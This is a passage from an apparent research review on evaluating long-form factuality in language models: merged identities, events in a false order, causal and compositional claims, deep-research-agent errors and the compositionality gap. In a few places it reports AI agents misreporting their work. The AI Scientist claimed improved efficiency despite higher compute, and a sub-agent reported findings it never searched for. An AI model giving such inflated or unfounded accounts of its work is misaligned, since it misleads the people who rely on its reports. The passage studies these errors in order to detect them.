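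In a related failure, a model openly writes about the wrong person. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, a model that Amatya and colleagues had trained for factuality said it had little information and then wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. The answer received a factuality reward of 0.67, where the maximum is just under 1. A reader would recognize that the answer covers two people, so D-FActScore's grouping would not penalize the change of subject. Chiang and Lee had their annotators mark facts as irrelevant if they did not concern the requested name, and an automated version needs the same label.

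Citations don't prevent a model from merging several people into one biography. A common measure, citation recall, counts the sentences that their cited documents fully support. Each sentence in a merged biography can cite a page that supports it, even though the pages describe different people.

### Later tests with shared names

The models in the AmbigBio tests date from 2023. Later tests mostly use questions instead of biographies. For *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built 36,098 questions about names shared by several people, places or things, and gave models a document about each one that shared the name. A *merged answer* gives several answers without naming the person or thing that each belongs to. For example, when asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B replied that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Joseph R. Grundy served in the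 later period and Felix Grundy in the earlier one.

GPT-4 gave a complete answer, with each person named, to 58% of the questions when the prompt included two worked examples, 20 points more than without examples. Larger models were not always better. Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 tended to give merged or ambiguous answers where the smaller Mistral 7B named the person but left out some answers.

The automatic scoring in AmbigDocs checks whether the right names and answers appear in the text, but not which name goes with which answer. A reply that swapped Felix Grundy's dates with Joseph's would count as complete. Lee and colleagues found no such swap in 600 answers they read, so their results are probably sound, but a test of other models would need to check the pairing.

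Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, made the task harder by adding irrelevant documents and documents with planted errors. The best existing method they tested had an exact-match score of 32.6%, using Llama 3.3 70B. This score measures whether the model gives the valid answers and leaves out the planted ones, so it does not show how often the model merged people.

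Their own method gives each document to a separate copy of the model, and another copy then combines the answers. For example, given one document about the basketball player Michael Jordan and another about the professor of the same name, one copy outputs the birth year 1963, another outputs 1956, and the final answer includes both. On AmbigDocs, this method was up to 11.4 points more accurate than one that pools the documents. It groups facts by person before the model writes the final answer, whereas D-FActScore groups them afterwards.

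*mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles an expert's public work for use by AI agents, separates people with the same name even earlier. Before looking for sources, it runs one web search and uses a language model to check whether the expert's name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses the right person, or the run stops if it is unattended.

None of these works reports how often current models merge people in biographies. Llama's 16-point gap shows that the error can be common and that FActScore misses it, but the gap is a poor estimate of how often a model from 2026 makes this error.

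### True events in a false order

A text about one person can still mislead if it puts the events in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark MontageLie to test whether evaluators detect this error. It has 1,303 items, each with a long source text (a television episode transcript or a literary work) and a correct summary. GPT-4o mini lists the summary's events in chronological order, a program shuffles the list, and GPT-4o mini writes a new summary from it.

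The model adds one event at a time, and each prompt specifies that the new event happened after everything written so far. Zheng and colleagues chose this method because the model often failed to keep the shuffled order when given the whole list at once.

The difficulty of an item depends on the share of inverted pairs. A list of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and a pair is inverted if the event that happened later comes first. With ten events there are 45 pairs:

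| Level | Share of pairs inverted | Inverted pairs with ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 36–40 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 25–29 |
| Hard | 30–40% | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 3–6 |

An easy item tells the story almost backwards. An extreme one moves only an event or two.

MontageLie also includes correct summaries that use flashbacks or other changes in narration without misstating when anything happened, so an evaluator cannot rely on sentence order alone. For example, a biography can mention a queen's coronation before her childhood and still be correct, as long as the reader can tell which came first.

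### A score for order

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, separates *event facts*, which happen at some point in time, from *descriptive facts*, which have no place in a sequence. A model checks each fact against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the text under test does. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of pairs on which the two lists disagree. With $S_E$ and $S_D$ for the shares of event facts and descriptive facts that are correct, and $\alpha$ for the share of all facts that are events,

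$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \cdot S_D.$$

Suppose a text reads: "Mary was a daughter of Henry VIII. She was born in 1516 and became Queen of England. Parliament declared her illegitimate. It restored her to the line of succession." The text has one descriptive fact and four events, all correct. But Mary became queen in 1553, after Parliament had both declared her illegitimate and restored her to the succession. Two of the six pairs are therefore inverted, and the score is

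$$0.8 \times 1 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{6}\right) + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.73.$$

FActScore gives this text a score of 1 because all five facts have support. DoveScore's component scores are more useful than its total, since $S_E$ and $S_D$ are both 1 and only the order score is low. An evaluator who saw only the total of 0.73 could not distinguish this text from one with a few false facts.

DoveScore's order score gives every pair of events the same weight, however much their order affects the meaning. In a story with ten events, swapping two neighboring events inverts one pair out of 45 and lowers the score by at most about 2 points, even if the swap turns a reaction into a provocation, as in the story of Mike and Amy.

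### How well evaluators detect a false order

The results use AUC-ROC, which is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen reordered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. In the table, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B each read the whole source and summary and give a single rating. ROUGE-1 counts only the words the two texts share.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
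|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore (sentence by sentence) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, which follows from its design. DoveScore, using the same model for checking, scored nearly 15 points higher.

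DoveScore's results are less impressive against the whole-text judges. Its average is one point above GPT-4o mini's, and both judges did better than DoveScore at the extreme level. The judges were also at a disadvantage, because DoveScore has a step devoted to the order of events and their prompt doesn't mention it. They were prompted only to rate from 1 to 5 whether the source supports the summary. Zheng and colleagues did not test the same judges with an instruction to check the sequence, which would have been a fairer comparison.

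A score in the mid-50s may not reflect any sensitivity to order. ROUGE-1 averages 54 even though it ignores word order and so cannot detect a false sequence. AlignScore's results are almost the same at every level, whereas a method sensitive to order should do worse as fewer pairs are inverted. These scores probably reflect differences in wording, because GPT-4o mini wrote all the reordered summaries and the correct ones came from existing datasets. If so, the best results at the extreme level, between 58 and 59, are only slightly above what differences in wording can produce.

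The data are synthetic, although people checked a sample of 200 reordered texts and judged that the reordering had changed the meaning of at least 96% at each level. The test also doesn't include a frontier reasoning model. OpenAI's o3 did badly on the link errors in InFi-Check, but that task required naming the error, which is harder than giving a text a lower rating because of it.

### Is a reordered story false?

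Zheng and colleagues describe their texts as misleading stories made entirely of true statements. Whether that is right depends on the wording. Compare two ways of telling the end of Mary's story:

- "She became queen. Parliament declared her illegitimate."
- "She became queen, and Parliament then declared her illegitimate."

The second version explicitly states a false order of events. A splitter that follows the text should extract the claim that Parliament declared Mary illegitimate after she became queen, and an ordinary verifier could reject that claim by checking the two dates, without a special metric. If FActScore misses the error, it is because the splitter dropped the word "then".

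The first version only implies the order, so it is misleading on Grice's view but can be false on Cohen's. An evaluator needs a rule for such cases even without settling this dispute, because no list of extracted claims will contain the error. Counting it as an error seems right for biographies, histories and summaries, since readers of a narrative rely on its order.

MontageLie probably contains both kinds. The writing prompt forbade phrases such as "next" and "following that" but allowed small wording changes for smoothness. Human checkers looked for altered events and awkward transitions but did not count time words. The scores therefore don't show how much of the difficulty comes from order that the texts only imply.

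If the splitter has kept each stated order as a claim, sorting the events is only necessary for the orders that remain implied.

### How well models can sort events

DoveScore depends on its sorter, which Zheng and colleagues say is the part that most needs further research. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on newer models in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 360 stories, most without dates, and had five models state how every pair of events relates in time, choosing from 13 relations that included "before", "after", "during" and "overlaps". All five were small or fast models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, so the results do not show what the strongest systems can do.

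DeepSeek was right on 75% of the pairs it answered, and GPT-6-Luna on 73%. Always answering "before" would have been right on 59% and 62% of those pairs, respectively. Accuracy was higher for short stories. DeepSeek reached 82% on stories with 8 to 15 events, compared with 69% on stories with more than 40.

Both models had the most trouble with flashbacks. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of the before-and-after pairs it answered when either the story or the list of events in the prompt gave the events in the order they happened. When both gave the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite got only 23% to 38% right whenever the list was out of chronological order, which suggests that it relied on the list more than on the story.

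This could be a problem for DoveScore. Its splitter has instructions to list events chronologically, and the sorter then receives a list of events along with each text. If the sorter relies on the order of that list, it would return nearly the same order for the source and the reordered summary, and the order score would be close to 1 even though the summary has the events in the wrong order. Shuffling the list before each sort would at least keep the list from favoring one answer. Zheng and colleagues did not test for this effect.

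Even a good sorter makes enough mistakes to hide a subtle lie. With ten events, a 9% error rate affects about 4 of the 45 pairs, and an extreme item in MontageLie inverts 3 to 6 pairs. Some of the sorter's mistakes would only confuse "before" with "meets" (one event ends exactly when the next begins), without reversing the order. But DoveScore sorts twice, so it can make mistakes both times.

Checking a model's answers against each other can miss most of its errors. When Sakhawat and colleagues asked about each pair in both directions, DeepSeek contradicted itself on only 0.3% of pairs, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. Most errors seem to come from misreading the story, because it was rare for a model to have the right premises but fail to combine them.

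A sorted list also cannot represent events that overlap. Mary's reign and her marriage to Philip of Spain overlapped for years, but a sorter has to put one first. If it chooses differently for the two texts, DoveScore records a false inversion. Asking how the events relate in time, instead of sorting them, would avoid this in principle, but none of the five models identified overlaps with an F1 above 0.07.

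Output length was another obstacle. The models had to fill in a table covering every pair of events, and many rows had one symbol too many or too few. For stories with more than 40 events, a strict reading of the output left at least two thirds of the pairs unanswered. An evaluator should ask about a few events at a time.

These figures come from one prompt and one run. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote both the stories and the reference answers, and have not measured how much annotators agree. For 32 of the 360 stories, the reference answers are inconsistent, because no timeline satisfies all of them.

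### Causes

The story of Mike and Amy misleads readers about cause by shifting the blame, but DoveScore tests only the order of events. Order can refute a causal claim, because an effect cannot come before its cause, but a correct order does little to prove one. Mount Fuji was the highest mountain in Japan long before Tokyo had 14 million inhabitants, so the sentence that links these facts with "because" puts them in a possible order, even though the causal claim is false. In "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased", the order may likewise be correct and the suggested cause false.

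A causal claim therefore needs evidence for the connection itself. Neither D-FActScore nor DoveScore checks for such evidence. Zheng and colleagues mention CheckWhy, a 2024 dataset for verifying causal claims, as an example of fact-checking short, sentence-level claims rather than long texts.

A verifier may find passages for both facts and wrongly accept the whole sentence. This mistake is easier to spot if the verifier must quote a passage that states the connection between the facts.

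Another precaution is to change how the facts are connected and run the check again. For example, the verifier can judge "Tokyo has 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan", then the same sentence with cause and effect swapped. If it accepts both, it is checking the individual facts but not the causal claim. GPT-4o's poor performance on link errors in InFi-Check suggests that models of that generation would accept both fairly often.

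False causal claims, like invented details, tend to be labeled "undecided" because a search rarely finds evidence against them. If the facts have support but the causal link between them has none, the evaluator should record the two results separately. Labeling the whole claim "undecided" would suggest that the facts were in doubt, and labeling it "supported" would hide the error.

An implied cause is harder to check than a stated one, because the text contains no causal claim to extract. A second reader can answer a direct question, such as who provoked the violence, once from the source and once from the text being checked. If the answers differ, the text has changed the story, even if every event in it is real.

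### Conditions and comparisons

One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. For example, 1900 was not a leap year, so it refutes the claim that every year divisible by 100 is one. Examples that fit a rule don't establish it, so a checker needs a source that states the rule and any exceptions.

Comparisons are usually the easiest combinations to check, because two verified facts can settle them. Once the heights of Mount Fuji and Mont Blanc are verified, for example, a program can compare them. But the two values must measure the same thing. Comparing the population of one city proper with that of another city's whole metropolitan area, or comparing figures from different years, can give the wrong answer even when both numbers are right.

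A superlative may look like a single fact, but it compares one thing with all the others. To verify from heights alone that Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, an evaluator would need the height of every mountain in the country, while a single higher one would be enough to refute the claim. Finding a reliable source that states the claim directly is simpler, and the evaluator can then treat the claim as an atomic fact.

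## Checking conclusions drawn from several sources

Models sometimes infer conclusions that no source states directly. This happens mainly in long reports by *deep research agents*, language models that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked whether models answer long questions more accurately when they can retrieve documents. The agent reads four sources and concludes that retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and subject areas. The sources support the first claim but not the second, and one of them contradicts the third.

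### What a citation check misses

Evaluators often compare each sentence of a report with the source it cites. This skips sentences without a citation, and conclusions often have none. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, addresses this by sorting claims into types. It checks both cited claims and uncited claims whose support appears elsewhere in the report. For the uncited claims, it first traces back to find the relevant sources.

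A conclusion may also need several papers. If one paper reports that method A scored 70% on a test and another reports that method B scored 65%, neither paper alone shows that A did better. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that both tests were run in the same way. The verifier's instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) allow several pieces of evidence to support a claim jointly, but forbid filling in missing premises. If a source supports only one part of a claim, the verdict is "partial".

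That label also fits a conclusion that goes beyond its source. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that the labels "supported" and "unsupported" alone provide no category for a claim whose core matches the source but whose context is missing.

Even a claim that matches its source exactly can be false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a report which stated that some researchers propose training special models to evaluate long texts. The cited paper describes earlier work in the same way, but that work had only used existing language models as judges.

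*CompareDR* asks for separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. Evidence that the verifier finds later can't change the first verdict. The two verdicts can also diverge across whole systems. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), agents became less accurate as they searched more deeply, while surface measures of their citations stayed stable.

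### Errors of collection, analysis and generalization

Huang and colleagues listed 22 error types after a pilot study of real reports and grouped them by stage of research. Collection errors are in the evidence the agent gathers, analysis errors are in how it interprets that evidence, and generalization errors are in how far it extends the result. The table shows about half of the types. The last column, which is not part of their list, applies the distinction between atomic and compositional errors.

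| Stage | Error | Example | Atomic or compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Fabricated source | A citation to a study that does not exist | Atomic |
| Collection | Mis-sourced evidence | A preprint described as a 2023 *Nature* paper | Atomic |
| Collection | Biased sampling | English-language news used to infer global media trends | Compositional |
| Collection | Out-of-date source | A 2019 draft cited although the 2024 version reversed it | Depends on the claim |
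| Analysis | Entity swap | "Faithfulness" reported when the study measured only F1 | Atomic |
| Analysis | Causal projection | "Retrieval reduces hallucination", from observational data | Compositional |
| Analysis | Cross-study conflation | One method "outperforms" another, though no study compared them | Compositional |
| Analysis | Cherry-picked synthesis | A positive trial cited and a null meta-analysis ignored | Compositional |
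| Generalization | Single-study certainty | A claim about a whole industry from one lab study | Compositional |
| Generalization | Conditional collapse | "In low-resource settings" dropped from a claim | Compositional |
| Generalization | Over-scope leap | A result about web questions extended to biomedicine | Compositional |

A generalization error can look atomic because it may be a single statement. For example, a splitter will extract "This method always improves performance" as one claim, and reading that claim by itself doesn't reveal that it combines findings incorrectly. The evaluator has to check the evidence the report gives for it. If the report describes the studies' findings accurately but those findings don't support "always", the error is compositional.

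Base-rate neglect, one type on the list, can occur without any false statement. A reported 50% gain in recall, for example, can be accurate but misleading if recall rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Readers sometimes cannot tell from the report alone at which stage an error occurred. The list separates omitting counter-evidence during collection from cherry-picking during analysis, but the example for each is a report that cites a trial and ignores a meta-analysis (a study that pools many trials) with a different result. Presumably, the agent never found the meta-analysis in the first case and found it but left it out in the second. Only a record of the agent's searches would show which happened.

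### How well specialists find the errors

To test human experts, Huang and colleagues altered real sentences according to the list and hid them among unaltered ones. In one sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance genes. In another, about a study of 245 Duolingo learners, they changed grit from one of the factors associated with better listening scores to the primary factor, and wrote that motivation and age had little influence. For true test sentences, they chose narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

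The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each expert wrote research questions in an area where they had published, and AI systems wrote reports answering those questions. The expert then checked about 40 sentences in each of three reports. Working alone, the experts labeled 60.8% of the hidden test sentences correctly.

Three rounds of auditing followed the unaided round (Huang and colleagues count all four). The experts saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasons for the same sentences, then decided whether to change their own labels. Each round used a stronger verifier, and accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than when labeling alone.

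Accuracy here is the share of correct labels, with no correction for how many test sentences were false. Huang and colleagues give the ratio of supported to unsupported sentences as 1:4, so always answering "unsupported" would score 80%. The actual counts are 120 altered sentences out of 143, so the same strategy would score 84%. The experts still scored below 84% after the first audit.

The unaided score of 60.8% shows that specialists accept many false statements. They must have caught between 53% and 73% of the altered sentences, depending on how many of the 23 true ones they got right. By the same arithmetic, they caught at least 89% of the altered sentences after the last audit and accepted at least 10 of the true ones.

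It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better judgment. According to the published percentages, the experts were wrong and the verifier was right on 40 sentences in the first audit, and the experts corrected 32 of them. In the 23 opposite cases, they kept their correct label 19 times. This could reflect careful weighing of reasons, but most of the sentences were false, so rejecting every sentence that either party had rejected would produce a similar pattern. Separate accuracy figures for true and altered sentences would help distinguish the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report them.

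### Verifying with whole documents

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier in the last two audits, uses the entire report as context for the sentence it is checking. It then generates several search queries, has a model summarize the documents it finds, and uses follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search a second time before giving a verdict with reasons. SAFE, by contrast, bases its verdicts only on search snippets.

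Huang and colleagues label whole sentences because splitting them into claims introduces errors. They label a sentence contradictory if any part is contradicted, and inconclusive if no part is contradicted but at least one is unresolved. Labeling whole sentences keeps causes, conditions and comparisons intact, but the label doesn't show what went wrong. For example, one sentence says that three sets of questions require several steps of reasoning, which is false of one of them, Natural Questions. This single atomic error makes the whole sentence contradictory, and DeepFact-Eval missed it. Annotators also chose an error category for each unsupported sentence, but Huang and colleagues don't publish totals by category.

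The table shows results on 621 sentences, including the altered ones. Every verifier used GPT-4.1. Precision is the share of accepted sentences that were supported, and recall is the share of supported sentences that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
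| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, in groups of ten | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, which rejected most of the supported sentences. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a verifier, accepted almost any sentence on the right topic. About 59% of the test sentences are supported, so a verifier that always answered "supported" would have been more accurate than both SAFE and VeriScore.

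The comparison favors DeepFact-Eval in two ways. SAFE judges atomic facts, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it, so one mistaken rejection would fail a true sentence. Experts had also revised the reference labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to its verifiers' tendencies, and they plan to have experts recheck the labels periodically.

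Cost limits how much of a report anyone can check this way. At $1.16 per sentence, checking a report with 300 checkable sentences would cost about $350. Checking related sentences in groups of ten costs less than a fifth as much but lowers accuracy by 7 points.

DeepFact-Eval also found overgeneralization in human-made data. SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, marks "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The study behind that label found no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation was more frequent in patients (0.7%) than in other women (0.4%). Although this difference was uncertain, the study can't support a claim about the whole gene.

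### Conclusions from an agent's own experiments

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, mainly about the behavior of language models, by running their own experiments. An agent receives the research question but not the original design or result, and draws conclusions from its experiments. A model then splits those conclusions into claims and compares them with the published finding.

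Wang and colleagues sorted the claims unsupported by the finding into four categories. Contradictory claims conflict with the finding, unrelated claims do not address the question, and overgeneralized claims are too broad for the evidence. Alternative claims are plausible, but the original results do not support them. The table shows the percentage of each agent's unsupported claims that fall into each category.

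| Agent | Contradictory | Unrelated | Overgeneralized | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 42.0 | 47.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 70.9 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

Overgeneralization looks rare here, but the counts seem to be small. The percentages are consistent with totals of only 55 to 88 unsupported claims per agent, in which case Claude Code's 12.7% would be seven claims. Most of the runs also date from August 2025, so they used older models.

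The categories are based on how a claim compares with the published answer, so they can miss the reasoning error behind it. In one run, an agent tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher hospital costs for some racial groups. Only 182 of 500 responses were usable. Predicted costs averaged $300 to $1,833 more for each of the other groups than for White patients, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The agent concluded that GPT-3.5 did not predict disproportionately high costs for any group. The published study did find differences, so this conclusion counts as contradictory. The agent's mistake was closer to a generalization error, because it treated the lack of a significant difference in a weak test as evidence of no difference.

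Rasheed and colleagues describe a plainer case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The agent was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The agent's paper nevertheless claimed improved training efficiency, wrongly inferring it from the higher accuracy.

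### How common these errors are

Researchers can use altered sentences to find which errors a verifier misses, but not to measure how often models make those errors, because the researchers choose how many of each to insert. In DeepFact's test set, 27.0% of the unaltered sentences were unsupported. That is probably higher than the rate in whole reports, since Huang and colleagues oversampled sentences that an automatic checker had flagged.

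The most direct count of overgeneralization comes from summaries of single scientific texts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) covers 4,900 summaries by ten models. In a comparison with human-written summaries, the models' odds of making a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of probabilities unless the event is rare. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many. Newer models tended to do worse, though the newest in the study date from early 2025.

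Studies of research agents from 2026 mostly count broader kinds of error:

- *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traces the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was really a running time of 1.57 seconds.
- *Mr.LHDR* (2026) analyzes 17,409 failed steps by 25 systems on research tasks that involve images as well as text. The failures were concentrated in two groups: models overriding the evidence with what they already believed, and conclusions that their own reasoning did not adequately support. Language models made both the pass-or-fail judgments and the diagnoses.
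- *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records 12,712 failures across 800 analyses of agents' work. Invented evidence varied widely between systems, from 13 cases for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5 mini.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) assigns 19.0% of failures to "strategic content fabrication" and 4.3% to "deficient analytical rigor". *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* reports that nearly all synthesized health conclusions contain at least one fact that the reference reviews do not support, but that count includes atomic errors.

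None of these figures gives the share of conclusions in ordinary reports that claim more than the evidence supports, and they can't be combined because their denominators differ. The misplaced numbers are the most useful result for someone checking a paper, because they show that a number can appear in the agent's files and still be mislabeled in the paper, so the label has to be checked too. Misplaced numbers are atomic errors, like the misdated approval of the Ebola vaccine.

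### Checking the step from evidence to conclusion

Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents record how each claim depends on its sources and on intermediate reasoning, including any conflicts between sources. They suggest several measures for such records, but their paper is a statement of position and does not test them on real agents. One measure, *provenance soundness*, is the share of citations that support their claim:

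$$\text{PSnd} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(c,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}[v(c,s) > \tau],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every pair of a claim $c$ and a source $s$ that it cites, $v$ is how strongly the source supports the claim, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold.

This formula penalizes legitimate synthesis. If a report compares methods A and B by citing one paper on each, neither paper alone supports the comparison, so both pairs fail even when the conclusion is correct. Judging all the sources for a claim together, as *CompareDR* allows, would be better. Another measure, *contradiction transparency*, is the share of source conflicts that the report discloses. It would expose cherry-picking if the agent had found the conflicting source.

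Rasheed and colleagues blame poor citations on retrieval by similarity. A search for evidence that a treatment works also returns papers showing that it doesn't, because both mention the same treatment and symptom. They argue that larger models cannot fix this, which seems too strong because retrieval only selects the passages, and the model that reads them can still recognize whether they show that the treatment works.

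A good record also has to include what the agents within a system pass to each other. In an example from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a sub-agent reported that a candidate met a condition about having given seven talks, although the log showed no searches by that sub-agent. The main agent accepted the report and presented further details as if it had confirmed them too. Under the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), people compare a report's sentences with the notes and source list that the writing agent received, without opening any web pages. They can tell whether the writing agent departed from its notes, but not whether the notes were true.

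Without such a record, the evaluator can manually list the facts that a conclusion depends on, check each one, and then compare the conclusion with them for population, setting, period and strength. The AI Scientist's claim fails this comparison because "efficiency" needs a fact about cost, and the only one available is evidence against the claim. For a broad conclusion, the evaluator should also search for contrary evidence, since the report may include only favorable sources.

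## Telling a missing fact from a failed combination

An error category describes what is wrong with a text but doesn't show why the model made the mistake. Suppose a model states that the author of *1984* was born in 1894. George Orwell was born in 1903, so this is an atomic error, a wrong year. The model may have learned the wrong birth year for Orwell, or it may associate the book with Aldous Huxley, who was born in 1894. It may also have learned both that Orwell wrote the book and that he was born in 1903, but failed to combine the two facts.

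### The test

An evaluator can separate these causes with three questions: who wrote *1984*, when Orwell was born, and when the author of *1984* was born. A wrong answer to either of the first two points to a missing fact. If the model gets both right and the third wrong, the combination failed. Over many such cases, the rate of failed combinations is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cases with every part right and the combination wrong}}{\text{cases with every part right}}.$$

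Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 and called it the *compositionality gap*. They measured it in the GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The third question is a *two-hop* question because the first fact leads to a *bridge* (Orwell) and the second leads from the bridge to the answer.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on later models and found a smaller gap in larger models and in models that reason before answering.

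| Comparison | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank less and less as models grew, and it did not shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. These figures pool four tasks with 100 examples each, and two of the tasks (translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling it) involve no encyclopedic facts. The gap also varies widely by task. For the 3B version of Llama 3, it ranged from 20% to 100% over a wider set of tasks.

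*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small version of the test. Three models with one to two billion parameters correctly answered 19 or 20 of 20 questions about each single fact, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. They typically gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Qwen3-1.7B answered all the single-fact questions correctly, but its gap was 40% with one phrasing of the combined questions (12 correct) and 30% with another (14 correct).

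### Working the numbers

Suppose a model knows each of two facts 80% of the time, and knowing one makes it neither more nor less likely to know the other. It then knows both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If it answers 50 of 100 combined questions correctly, and none of those answers is a lucky guess, the cases divide as follows:

| | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 50 | 14 |
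| At least one fact missing | 0 | 36 |

Of the 50 wrong answers, 36 come from a missing fact and 14 from a failed combination. The gap is 14/64, or 22%. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead gives 14/50, or 28%. Studies differ in which denominator they use, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

The 22% depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row of the next table, the model scores 80% on each single question and 50% on the combined one.

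| What is true of the model | Cases with both facts known | Failed combinations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent knowledge, no guessing | 64 | 14 | 22% |
| It knows both facts in the same 80 cases | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| Its knowledge of the two facts overlaps as little as possible | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| It gets 6 of the 50 right answers without knowing both facts | 64 | 20 | 31% |
| It guesses on the single questions, which offer four options | 54 | 4 | 7% |

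Correlated knowledge is likely in practice, because a model trained on a lot of text about a person tends to get several facts about them right. The evaluator can solve the problems in the first four rows by recording the three answers for each case instead of multiplying averages. That doesn't solve the problem in the last row, where a lucky guess makes a missing fact look like a failed combination. Open questions help with this, as does asking for each fact in several ways, which Calderon and colleagues did when they tested recall.

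A model that knows both facts but can't combine them may still answer correctly through a shortcut. One of the 20 chains in the small test goes from the Eiffel Tower to France, and from France to its capital, Paris. A model can answer "Paris" because the tower stands there, without using the second fact. Such questions make the gap look smaller than it is.

It is hard to tell from a model's internal states whether it took a shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a technique that maps the internal state at each layer to the nearest words. When Llama 3 (3B) translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the intermediate layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy, so its absence doesn't mean that the model guessed.

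### Right answers with a wrong part

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, guarded more carefully against shortcuts. They gave the model two documents, one with the bridge and one with the answer, and discarded every question their models could answer without all the necessary documents. One remaining question asks what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she was chief of protocol.

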